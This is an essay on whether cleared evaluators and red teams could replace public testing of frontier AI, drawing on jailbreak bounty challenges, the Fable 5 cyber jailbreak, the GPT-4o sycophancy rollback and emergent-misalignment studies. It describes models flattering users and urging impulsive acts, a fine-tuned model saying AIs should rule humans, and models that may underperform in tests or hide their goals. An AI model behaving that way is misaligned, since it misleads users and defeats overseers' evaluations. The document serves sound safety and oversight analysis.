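# Whether security-cleared evaluators and red teams could replace public access to frontier AI models

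## What a secret AI program would shut out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies build these models and release them to the public through a chat product, a paid programming interface or downloadable files, so anyone can start looking for faults on the day of release. Academics, hackers, journalists and ordinary customers find failures that the developer's staff missed, and they usually publish what they find. A government that developed frontier AI under classification, with no public release, would lose all of these testers.

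One proposed substitute for public access is to admit a smaller group of security-cleared evaluators and red teams. Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves, while red teams act as adversaries, looking for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. Whether this group could match public scrutiny of a model depends largely on the standard used to compare them.

The United States has announced no secret program of this kind. Companies still develop the frontier models, and the White House has mostly asked them to police themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the companies behind a voluntary accord with President Trump had promised to hire outside auditors before the end of the year and wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The intelligence services have nonetheless become more involved in AI. Fortune's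 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that Trump chose Clayton for the role in October. The force's announced job is coordination, and Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, which a secret program would be unlikely to do.

Others want the government to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. But Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison is steering AI policy off course.

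### The proposals

The most official call for a national project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", the defense priority that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation contains nothing about testing or secrecy, though the words "Manhattan Project" may suggest secrecy to some readers. Someone could support the whole text and still expect a public release.

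Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a secret AI program, mainly as a forecast, in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the government to be running an AGI effort in some form by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or through a joint venture of the leading companies. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling the most sensitive classified material.

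Aschenbrenner would involve Congress in his version of the Manhattan Project and have the Senate confirm key officials. He notes that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the original. But he relies on the chain of command to keep the program safe, and he doubts that years of careful evaluation and standard-setting could keep up with a crisis that changes by the week. He also admits that hardly anyone has figured out how the checks and balances would work.

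*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill that gap. It covers ways to make a government takeover less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is likely or wise. Its main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts to which Congress would give binding authority.

The project would have to stop for board review before pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after it, before its own staff began using the model, and whenever it wanted to give the model more data, computing power or access to other systems. Each time, the technical team would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and the board would have to approve by a supermajority. If the team could not make the case, the project would not proceed, even if the only reason was that nobody yet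 knew how to make one.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities, comes fairly close to this. The department must let the board's members in and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject the recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse would remove the option to reject them.

The paper places two separate teams below the board. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work. A risk-monitoring team would only estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people making the trade-offs do not also produce the estimates. Staff could take technical objections to a panel that must resolve them, and a surrogate would speak for anyone who wished to remain anonymous. Even a junior technician could briefly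 halt a training run, while longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval.

The paper describes seven such features, and testing by the public is not among them. It suggests recruiting board members and auditors from independent research groups, including METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center (CAISSI since autumn 2026). The board's main evidence would therefore still come from the project's own technical teams. That arrangement is uncomfortable because the paper concedes elsewhere that the science of evaluating models is immature and that a model may deliberately underperform in a test or conceal its goals. A second, unrelated set of examiners would be most valuable under those conditions.

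In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) want the project to work with universities and with outside organizations that specialize in AI auditing, evaluation and control. They would probably put the Department of Energy in charge. They insist that overseers talk directly to the researchers, because they heard repeatedly that companies' policy teams filter what officials learn. But they also say that information behind major decisions must stay within a small circle. They acknowledge the conflict and leave most of it for the project's designers to resolve.

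### Why proponents want secrecy

The main fear is that someone will steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training, because whoever copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to take them, and that this alone would justify a government project. Such a project would bring intense vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave.

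Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already. Their evidence is hard to weigh because it rests heavily on more than 100 interviews, many with people they do not name, and they have blacked out parts of the text. But they also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, so the danger is real even if China has not penetrated every laboratory.

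AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains a security scale that researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, devised for AI developers. The lowest level, SL1, stops amateurs. The highest, SL5, should stop the best state espionage services, which can spend years on an operation with more than a thousand people, including hackers, recruiters of insiders, and specialists who tamper with hardware before delivery.

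Guards and thick walls do not stop people from learning a model's secrets by using it, and this kind of leak bears most directly on public access. In distillation, someone collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending queries through its programming interface. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including its weights. Rivals can copy a model through the same access that outsiders use to look for its faults.

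Sabotage is the next concern. Harris and Harris report that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a multibillion-dollar data center for six months, and they worry about Chinese components that arrive already compromised. This is a good reason to guard buildings, suppliers and staff, but by itself it gives little reason to keep outsiders from using the finished model. Harris and Harris also accept that nobody could hide a project of this size, because its energy use would reveal it. Secrecy could protect only the content of the program. Since its existence would be known anyway, the program could presumably publish its evaluators' names and working terms.

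Misuse is another reason for secrecy. A model that can help design a biological weapon or break into critical systems is dangerous in the wrong hands, and nobody can recall its weights once they are public. Aschenbrenner opposes releasing the most advanced models openly because China and terrorist groups would get them too. He does expect developers to keep openly releasing models that lag the frontier by a couple of years. The public would then still be able to study AI, but what people learned from these older models might not hold for the secret one.

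Keeping a model secret does not require barring almost everyone from using it. Nevo pointed out that even SL5 would not put a whole organization inside a SCIF, because most work at an AI laboratory does not require reading the weights of the full frontier model. Much evaluation does not require it either. The security argument for restricting access is strong for open weights and anonymous internet access, but much weaker for a known person at a monitored terminal.

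### Who examines a released model

Public access to a model takes several quite different forms. The largest group of people uses the company's product, typing questions and uploading files. They always reach the model through the company's filters and hidden instructions, and the company can close their accounts. Few of them think of themselves as testers, but they bring languages, professions and purposes that no test plan lists.

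Customers of the programming interface (API) connect their own software to the model. They can send it ten thousand small variations of the same question to measure how often it fails, and they can compare one version of the model with the next. Businesses that build products on the API also discover what breaks when the model does real work for weeks.

Some researchers go further and fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples, either through a service the developer sells or on a copy they hold. This lets them test whether safety training survives deliberate tampering, and how little tampering it takes to undo it.

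People who hold open weights have the most freedom. They can remove the safeguards, examine the model's internal computations as it produces an answer, and rerun an experiment on the same file years later, and no developer can take away their access. But the most capable models are rarely available in this form, so the deepest public scrutiny tends to fall on models somewhat behind the best.

A secret program would close all these routes to the public, but it could reopen any of them to people it had cleared. It could open even the last route for a model whose weights no company would publish. Proponents of cleared testing can fairly claim that a few people with that access might see things that millions of chat users never could.

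### What a clearance does and does not give

Officials clear a person by investigating them, often for months, and finding them eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what their assigned task requires. Officials may also put especially sensitive material in a compartment, which even people with the highest clearance can't see unless they are admitted individually.

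Suppose a program clears a microbiologist to test whether its model helps with dangerous pathogens. She may see the model's answers about pathogens but nothing about how it was trained or what another red team found when it tested the model's hacking ability. Someone who knows only that she is a "cleared evaluator" knows very little about how much of the system she has examined.

Cleared evaluators could come from universities, companies or research groups, and in 2026 CAISI began classified testing of commercial models with government staff. National laboratories and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) already employ many cleared scientists. The national laboratories are the Department of Energy's research laboratories, and contractors run most of them. Some operate user facilities, which outside scientists may use once reviewers have approved their proposals. An FFRDC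 is a research body, typically non-profit, that a federal agency sponsors long term. Most national laboratories are FFRDCs. Harris and Harris suggest that a consortium of FFRDCs might oversee the whole project, which would make the overseers colleagues of some of the most likely evaluators.

### Five tests of comparable scrutiny

Comparing only the number of testers would decide the question against cleared testers, and comparing only their access to the models might decide it in their favor, so neither comparison is fair on its own. Using five criteria together is fairer, though the criteria conflict. For example, adding testers means clearing more people, which takes time.

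1. Number and variety. How many people examine the model, and how different are they from one another? Thirty testers with the same training can overlook the same fault thirty times.

2. Depth of access. Can testers only ask questions, or can they also fine-tune the model, study its internals, remove its safeguards and read the training records? Here cleared testers could do better than the public, if their need-to-know is wide enough.

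3. Independence. Who selects the testers, who pays them, and who can end their access or their careers? A tester who wants the program to succeed may be perfectly honest and still hesitate before reporting something that would stop it.

4. Speed. How long does it take from the moment a model exists until a fault reaches somebody who can act on it? The public starts only at release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model can become dangerous during training or internal use, when outsiders have nothing to test, so cleared evaluators could have a head start, provided they already hold their clearances when the training run begins.

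5. Consequence. Can other people check a finding, and does it force a change? When a customer publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, strangers can try it within the hour, and the developer has to answer to buyers and the press. A classified finding has no such audience. Someone with the necessary access has to repeat the test, and someone with authority over the program has to be obliged to respond.

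## What outsiders find when a model is public

When a company releases a model, people use it in ways the company never planned. Most of what they notice interests no one else. But sometimes the model does something odd, and other people are curious enough to look into it, which leads to a correction.

Suppose a tax adviser notices that a chatbot agrees with whatever figure her client proposes. One bad reply proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently a minute later. She posts the exchange, and strangers try it with other wording, in other languages and on competing models. Some of them fail to reproduce it. Then someone with programming access asks the question a thousand times and counts how often the model agrees. Others can check that rate, and the developer can compare it with the previous version's.

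If somebody publishes the method along with the result, critics can argue that the test was unfair, and researchers can look for the same fault in other models. The developer can search for the cause in places outsiders can't reach, such as the training data, and then change the model. The people who complained can check whether the change worked. Nobody is in charge of this process, and it can stop at any step. The person who notices a fault may not report it, or the developer may decide that it isn't worth fixing.

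When a model is public, testers find some faults by looking for them, such as a way past a filter, while other faults turn up that nobody had planned to test for. The difference matters for cleared evaluators because a secret program can give a small team a list of known dangers, but it can't list dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Faults that testers set out to find

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give answers that its developer has tried to block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had outsiders test a new defense against jailbreaks, first an invited group and then anyone who wanted to take part.

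*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defense. Smaller AI models called classifiers check what the user types and what the main model writes, and block the exchange when they detect forbidden content. The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which get the model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field in detail. An untrained person trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to them.

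For the first test, 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of them, chosen for their experience, free time and ethical judgment, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers submitted 113 reports, and no report contained successful answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five successful answers, and the best tester got six across all their reports.

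The open demonstration ran for a week in February 2025. Anthropic published the results in a web post with the same title as the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

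| | Invited program | Open demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chat interactions |
| Target | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the program, one retry after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading on request |
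| Answered every question | Nobody | Four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The public participants did better than the invited testers, perhaps with less work, but the two groups probably attacked quite different systems. The invited testers faced a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The company doesn't explicitly say which version guarded the public demonstration, though the focus on chemical weapons suggests it was the newer one. Participants in the demonstration could also have their answers graded immediately, which Anthropic acknowledges made their task easier than a real attacker's. The extra people, the more permissive filter and the quicker feedback could each explain the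 result.

The numbers of people and hours are also rough. Sharma and colleagues calibrated their estimate of the hours with testers' own reports, which may have inflated it. According to Anthropic's chart, 339 people passed the first question in the demonstration, so more may have tried. The timing of the successes is more informative. Had the demonstration ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody got through. A cleared team that finds nothing in a week of testing could give similar false reassurance.

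Even this narrow search found faults Anthropic hadn't asked about. One invited tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that the classifier had worked. It was badly connected to the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged it. Many of the highest-scoring reports also owed their scores more to weaknesses in the grading than to holes in the defense.

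The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) objected to the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps, and Anthropic's headline result left out these partial successes. The paper does report them, but its headline result depends on a definition that Anthropic chose.

Testing of this kind no longer depends on the public alone. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank HackerOne's testers for attacking a successor system, along with FAR.AI, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. When the danger is known in advance, government specialists can do some of the same work as bounty hunters.

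Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. Fable's suitability for the public therefore depended on its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

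Three days after the launch, both models were offline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and the Treasury secretary on June 11. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

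The two sides disagreed about how serious the fault was. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, and several were on sale to the public. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Administration officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous capabilities.

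Amazon's finding set off the suspension but may not have been the only reason for it. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions reported fears of unauthorized Chinese access, which Anthropic disputed. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

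Amazon was not an ordinary customer either. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to receive the earlier Mythos model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable, although it was unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. Amazon could probably have examined the model without a public release, so the case is weak evidence for public access. In some ways it resembles what cleared evaluators would do, because a trusted tester reported privately to senior officials, who acted within about a day. But the official letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out for itself what to fix.

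The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable. Without an agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, one finding had looked trivial to the company and grave to the government. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do and how easily they could learn the technique.

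### Faults that nobody had planned to test for

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. The fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model also fueled users' anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

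Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to it, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how two groups react to different versions. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the test results were good, despite the testers' unease.

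OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the reversal followed widespread reports that the model was supporting outright delusions and destructive ideas.

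In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often favor replies that agree with them, so this probably weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Outsiders could see the flattery but couldn't investigate its cause, because only OpenAI had the necessary records.

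Public attention may have helped prompt OpenAI to explain what happened. Willison (2025) called the company's first statement "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him. OpenAI published a much longer account a few days later, which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have written this account without the criticism of its first statement.

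It is also unclear how much the public contributed to the discovery. OpenAI was watching its own internal signals as well as user feedback over that weekend, so it might have noticed the fault without any press coverage. Ordinary users had already tried the model in the A/B test without raising an alarm. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a reply, even if the reply encouraged him to do something foolish. After the full release, many more people had whole conversations with the model and could show them to one another.

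OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and were researching related problems, but they hadn't turned this work into a test that a model had to pass. A good cleared team might well have shared the expert testers' unease, but that would have changed nothing unless somebody had been willing to stop a release because of it. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

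OpenAI also learned that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had realized. Such use had been much less common a year earlier. Examining the model alone could not have revealed this. A secret program would have fewer users, mostly officials, and a model that flatters them could do real damage when they ask it to assess their own plans.

In the same year, Betley and colleagues, who worked outside OpenAI, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with a reply that contained a security weakness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then wrote bad code and also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*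 (2025) opens with a chatbot whose only expected failing was poor programming. When asked for some philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans.

A person with only a chat account could not have run this experiment, because it required fine-tuning. OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, so the outside researchers had to use the company's paid fine-tuning service. They did not need access to the model's internals or its original training data. They also drew on earlier published work, adapting their coding examples from a set that other researchers had used in 2024.

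Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, then reproduced the effect and also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than the insecure code had. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. They found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so ordinary safety training didn't seem to cause the problem, but it didn't prevent it either.

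The researchers then looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. By comparing these features before and after the bad training, they narrowed 2.1 million down to ten that strongly controlled the misbehavior. The most important one was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the damaged models behave better. Two hundred examples of good behavior were enough to repair a model trained on insecure code. The researchers proposed watching such features for early signs of trouble in future models.

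Outsiders had found the effect, but they could not have done this work on GPT-4o because they had neither its weights nor the version without safety training. They could do similar work on open-weight models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies that found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's explanation on four open-weight models. They too found features linked to bad characters, and strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

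The features seemed to be connected with stories about villains and domination in the models' training text. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on such human-written documents, the effect did not reliably appear, but it did when they turned the same content into artificial questions and answers. The form of the training examples therefore matters as well as their content, and OpenAI's account may need some revision.

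Work on the effect was still going on in October 2026. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on three narrow subjects and collected 1,344 answers from each version to questions outside its subject. The medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial version 34.5% and the sports version 27.3%. These figures can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' results, because the groups used different questions and definitions of misalignment. But several groups have now seen the basic effect in models from different companies, so an error by the original team is an unlikely explanation.

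A secret program could easily let cleared evaluators fine-tune its model, but it might find it harder to give them a reason to ask the right question. An evaluator assigned to find out whether a model writes insecure code has no obvious need to know what it says about ruling the world. Under a strict need-to-know rule, she might have to ask permission before following up on an odd answer. The program could still learn from research on public models, since this effect occurs in several public model families, but someone inside would have to read that research and repeat the experiment on the secret model.

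### What public access misses

Most members of the public get only a shallow view of a model and usually can't tell what the developer has recently changed. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had included too little information. Users who noticed the flattery had to guess whether the model had changed or they had just asked it different questions.

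The safeguards also hide what a model can do. The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers never saw what the model would have told them without the classifiers. Anthropic graded the answers they obtained by comparing them with the output of an unguarded model that it kept private. Similarly, the public could use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. Customers could discover how well Fable's safeguards worked, but they could learn much less about the hacking ability that was the reason for those safeguards.

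Terms of service can discourage research too. A researcher testing safeguards behaves much like a criminal trying to get past them, and a company that forbids such attempts can close the researcher's account. Anthropic has described how it could look for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigate them more closely. It also requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. These precautions are reasonable, but they give a researcher without an agreement some reason to stop after a few blocked requests. It is hard to know how much research is lost this way, because people who decide not to start have no results to count.

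Bounty programs deal with part of this problem by giving testers permission and paying them. But the company chooses the questions and decides what counts as a success. That works well for faults the company already worries about, though the program may have no category for an unexpected finding, such as a model changing its character after training on bad code.

The most serious drawback of public access is that people can be harmed before anyone fixes a fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Not all of them will have used the flattering version, which was available for only a few days, but that is long enough for a person in crisis to act on bad advice. More dangerous abilities could lead to far greater harm, and the first outsider to find a fault might use it or sell it rather than report it. Anthropic screened its bounty hunters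 for ethical judgment and gave them questions whose answers were not hazardous in themselves, but a company can't choose who uses a publicly launched model or what they ask it.

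## Whether a few testers can match many

A small group of testers can find as many faults as a large one if each member is skilled enough. How skilled they have to be depends on the sizes of the two groups and on whether the members of each group tend to miss the same faults.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose each of n people independently has probability p of finding a certain fault. Each person misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

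In an invented example, 2,000 members of the public test a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. Someone finds it 86% of the time. If 40 cleared testers examine the same model and each has a 2% chance, someone finds it only 55% of the time, even though each tester is 20 times as likely to succeed as a member of the public. To match the public's 86%, each tester would need a chance of about 4.9%, or the program would need to clear about 60 more people with a 2% chance.

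The formula assumes that the testers are independent, and a cleared team probably wouldn't be. Its members may have taken the same courses and worked at the same few laboratories. They would probably use the same software and the same briefing about which dangers matter. If the briefing leaves out flattery, for example, all 40 may spend their time on weapons and hacking and miss the same faults. The fortieth tester would then add much less than the first.

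The beta-binomial model allows for this. All testers in the group share the same p for a given fault, but p varies from fault to fault, so they are likely to find some faults and very unlikely to find others. Suppose p still averages 4.88%, and the correlation between any two testers' results is 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. If one tester finds a fault, any other tester has about a 24% chance of finding it too. But for more than half of all faults, each tester's chance is below 1%.

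With these numbers, the chance that all 40 testers miss the fault is a product of 40 fractions:

3.805/4 × 4.805/5 × … × 42.805/43 ≈ 0.61

Someone therefore finds the fault only 39% of the time. Each fraction is the chance that the next tester misses the fault when all earlier testers have missed it. The first tester has a 4.9% chance of finding it. Once 39 people have failed, the fault is probably one that this group is bad at finding, so the fortieth tester's chance is less than 0.5%.

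| Testers | Average chance for each | Correlation | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 public | 0.1% | 0 | 86% |
| 2,000 public | 0.1% | 0.005 | 38% |
| 40 cleared | 2% | 0 | 55% |
| 40 cleared | 4.88% | 0 | 86% |
| 40 cleared | 4.88% | 0.2 | 39% |
| 80 cleared | 4.88% | 0.2 | 46% |
| 40 cleared | 19% | 0.2 | 86% |

Doubling the cleared team barely helps if the new members resemble the old ones. The team would need more than 90,000 such people to reach 86%.

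In the second row, a correlation of 0.005 is enough to bring the public down to the level of the correlated cleared team, because even a very slight tendency to miss the same things adds up in a group of 2,000. The public does better in this example only if its members are very different from one another. Nobody has measured either correlation for people who test AI models.

### People who fail together

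The classic evidence on this comes from software engineering. To make a critical system more reliable, engineers sometimes have several teams each write the same program independently. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used two versions for the flap controls of its A310 airliner, and Swedish railways did the same for signals. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

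Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked version.

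Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The published statistics imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but computers round numbers, so the results can differ in borderline cases. More than one student remembered only one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The specification caused neither mistake. The students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult, and Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may simply be harder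 than others. They also suggested that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The shared faults they had analyzed involved programs from both universities, so recruiting from a second institution may not be enough to make a team's mistakes independent. The most experienced real-time programmer in the experiment, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, also made several of the same faults as other programmers.

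The experiment used one small programming problem, and most of the participants had little professional experience. They were also writing programs, whereas evaluators look for faults in existing ones. Applying the result to evaluators is therefore an analogy, but a reasonable one, since a misconception that leads people to write a bug can also keep them from noticing it. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli agreed that engineers could not just assume independence. Almost twenty years after the experiment, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a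 debatable topic.

Members of the public share common human misconceptions too, so 2,000 people may miss a fault for the same reason as 40. But the cleared team's members are also selected, trained and briefed in the same way, which makes them more likely to miss the same faults as each other.

### New people or more effort

A program that can clear only a few people could ask them to work longer. Bug bounties give some idea of how well that works. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne.

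The number of bugs found grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so doubling the researchers went with about 2.14 times as many bugs. Individuals did much less well when they stayed with one program. On the fitted curve, a researcher's tenth find in the same program was about 70 times rarer than a first, but only about 11 times rarer when finds were counted across all programs. People who had stopped finding bugs in one company's software often still found them in another's.

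Maillart and colleagues concluded that each person finds the bugs that suit their particular skills and habits, then stops finding new ones. They advised companies to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping researchers who had already done well. They also expected private bounty programs to have a harder time, because choosing whom to invite is costly and reduces the number of participants.

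These figures don't prove that more people cause more discoveries, because software with more bugs may attract more researchers. The study also had no data on how much time researchers spent, and they had a financial reason to move on because bugs were easier to find in new programs. A salaried evaluator could stay with the same model for a year. Still, the results suggest that a secret program should regularly replace some of its testers instead of keeping the same 40, which would be difficult if each replacement had to wait for a clearance.

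More recently, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, but nobody found more than 13. Most of them found the same two, and only one or two people found most of the others. Without one of the ten, chosen at random, the group would have missed about four weaknesses on average. Some of this variety may reflect where people happened to look first, since the network was large and their time was short, but ten experts were clearly too few for any one of them to be redundant.

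Contests for attacking AI models have drawn far larger groups. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts made a model break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the models and tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that 464 people were as good as 2,000. Many successes also reused a weakness that had already been found, so the totals don't measure how many different weaknesses each group found.

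A few participants in the later contest mattered much more than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single participant, and the most successful attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. To recruit those four people and do without the other 460, the organizers of a selective program would have to know beforehand who the four were and be able to clear them, whereas the organizers of an open contest don't have to predict who will succeed.

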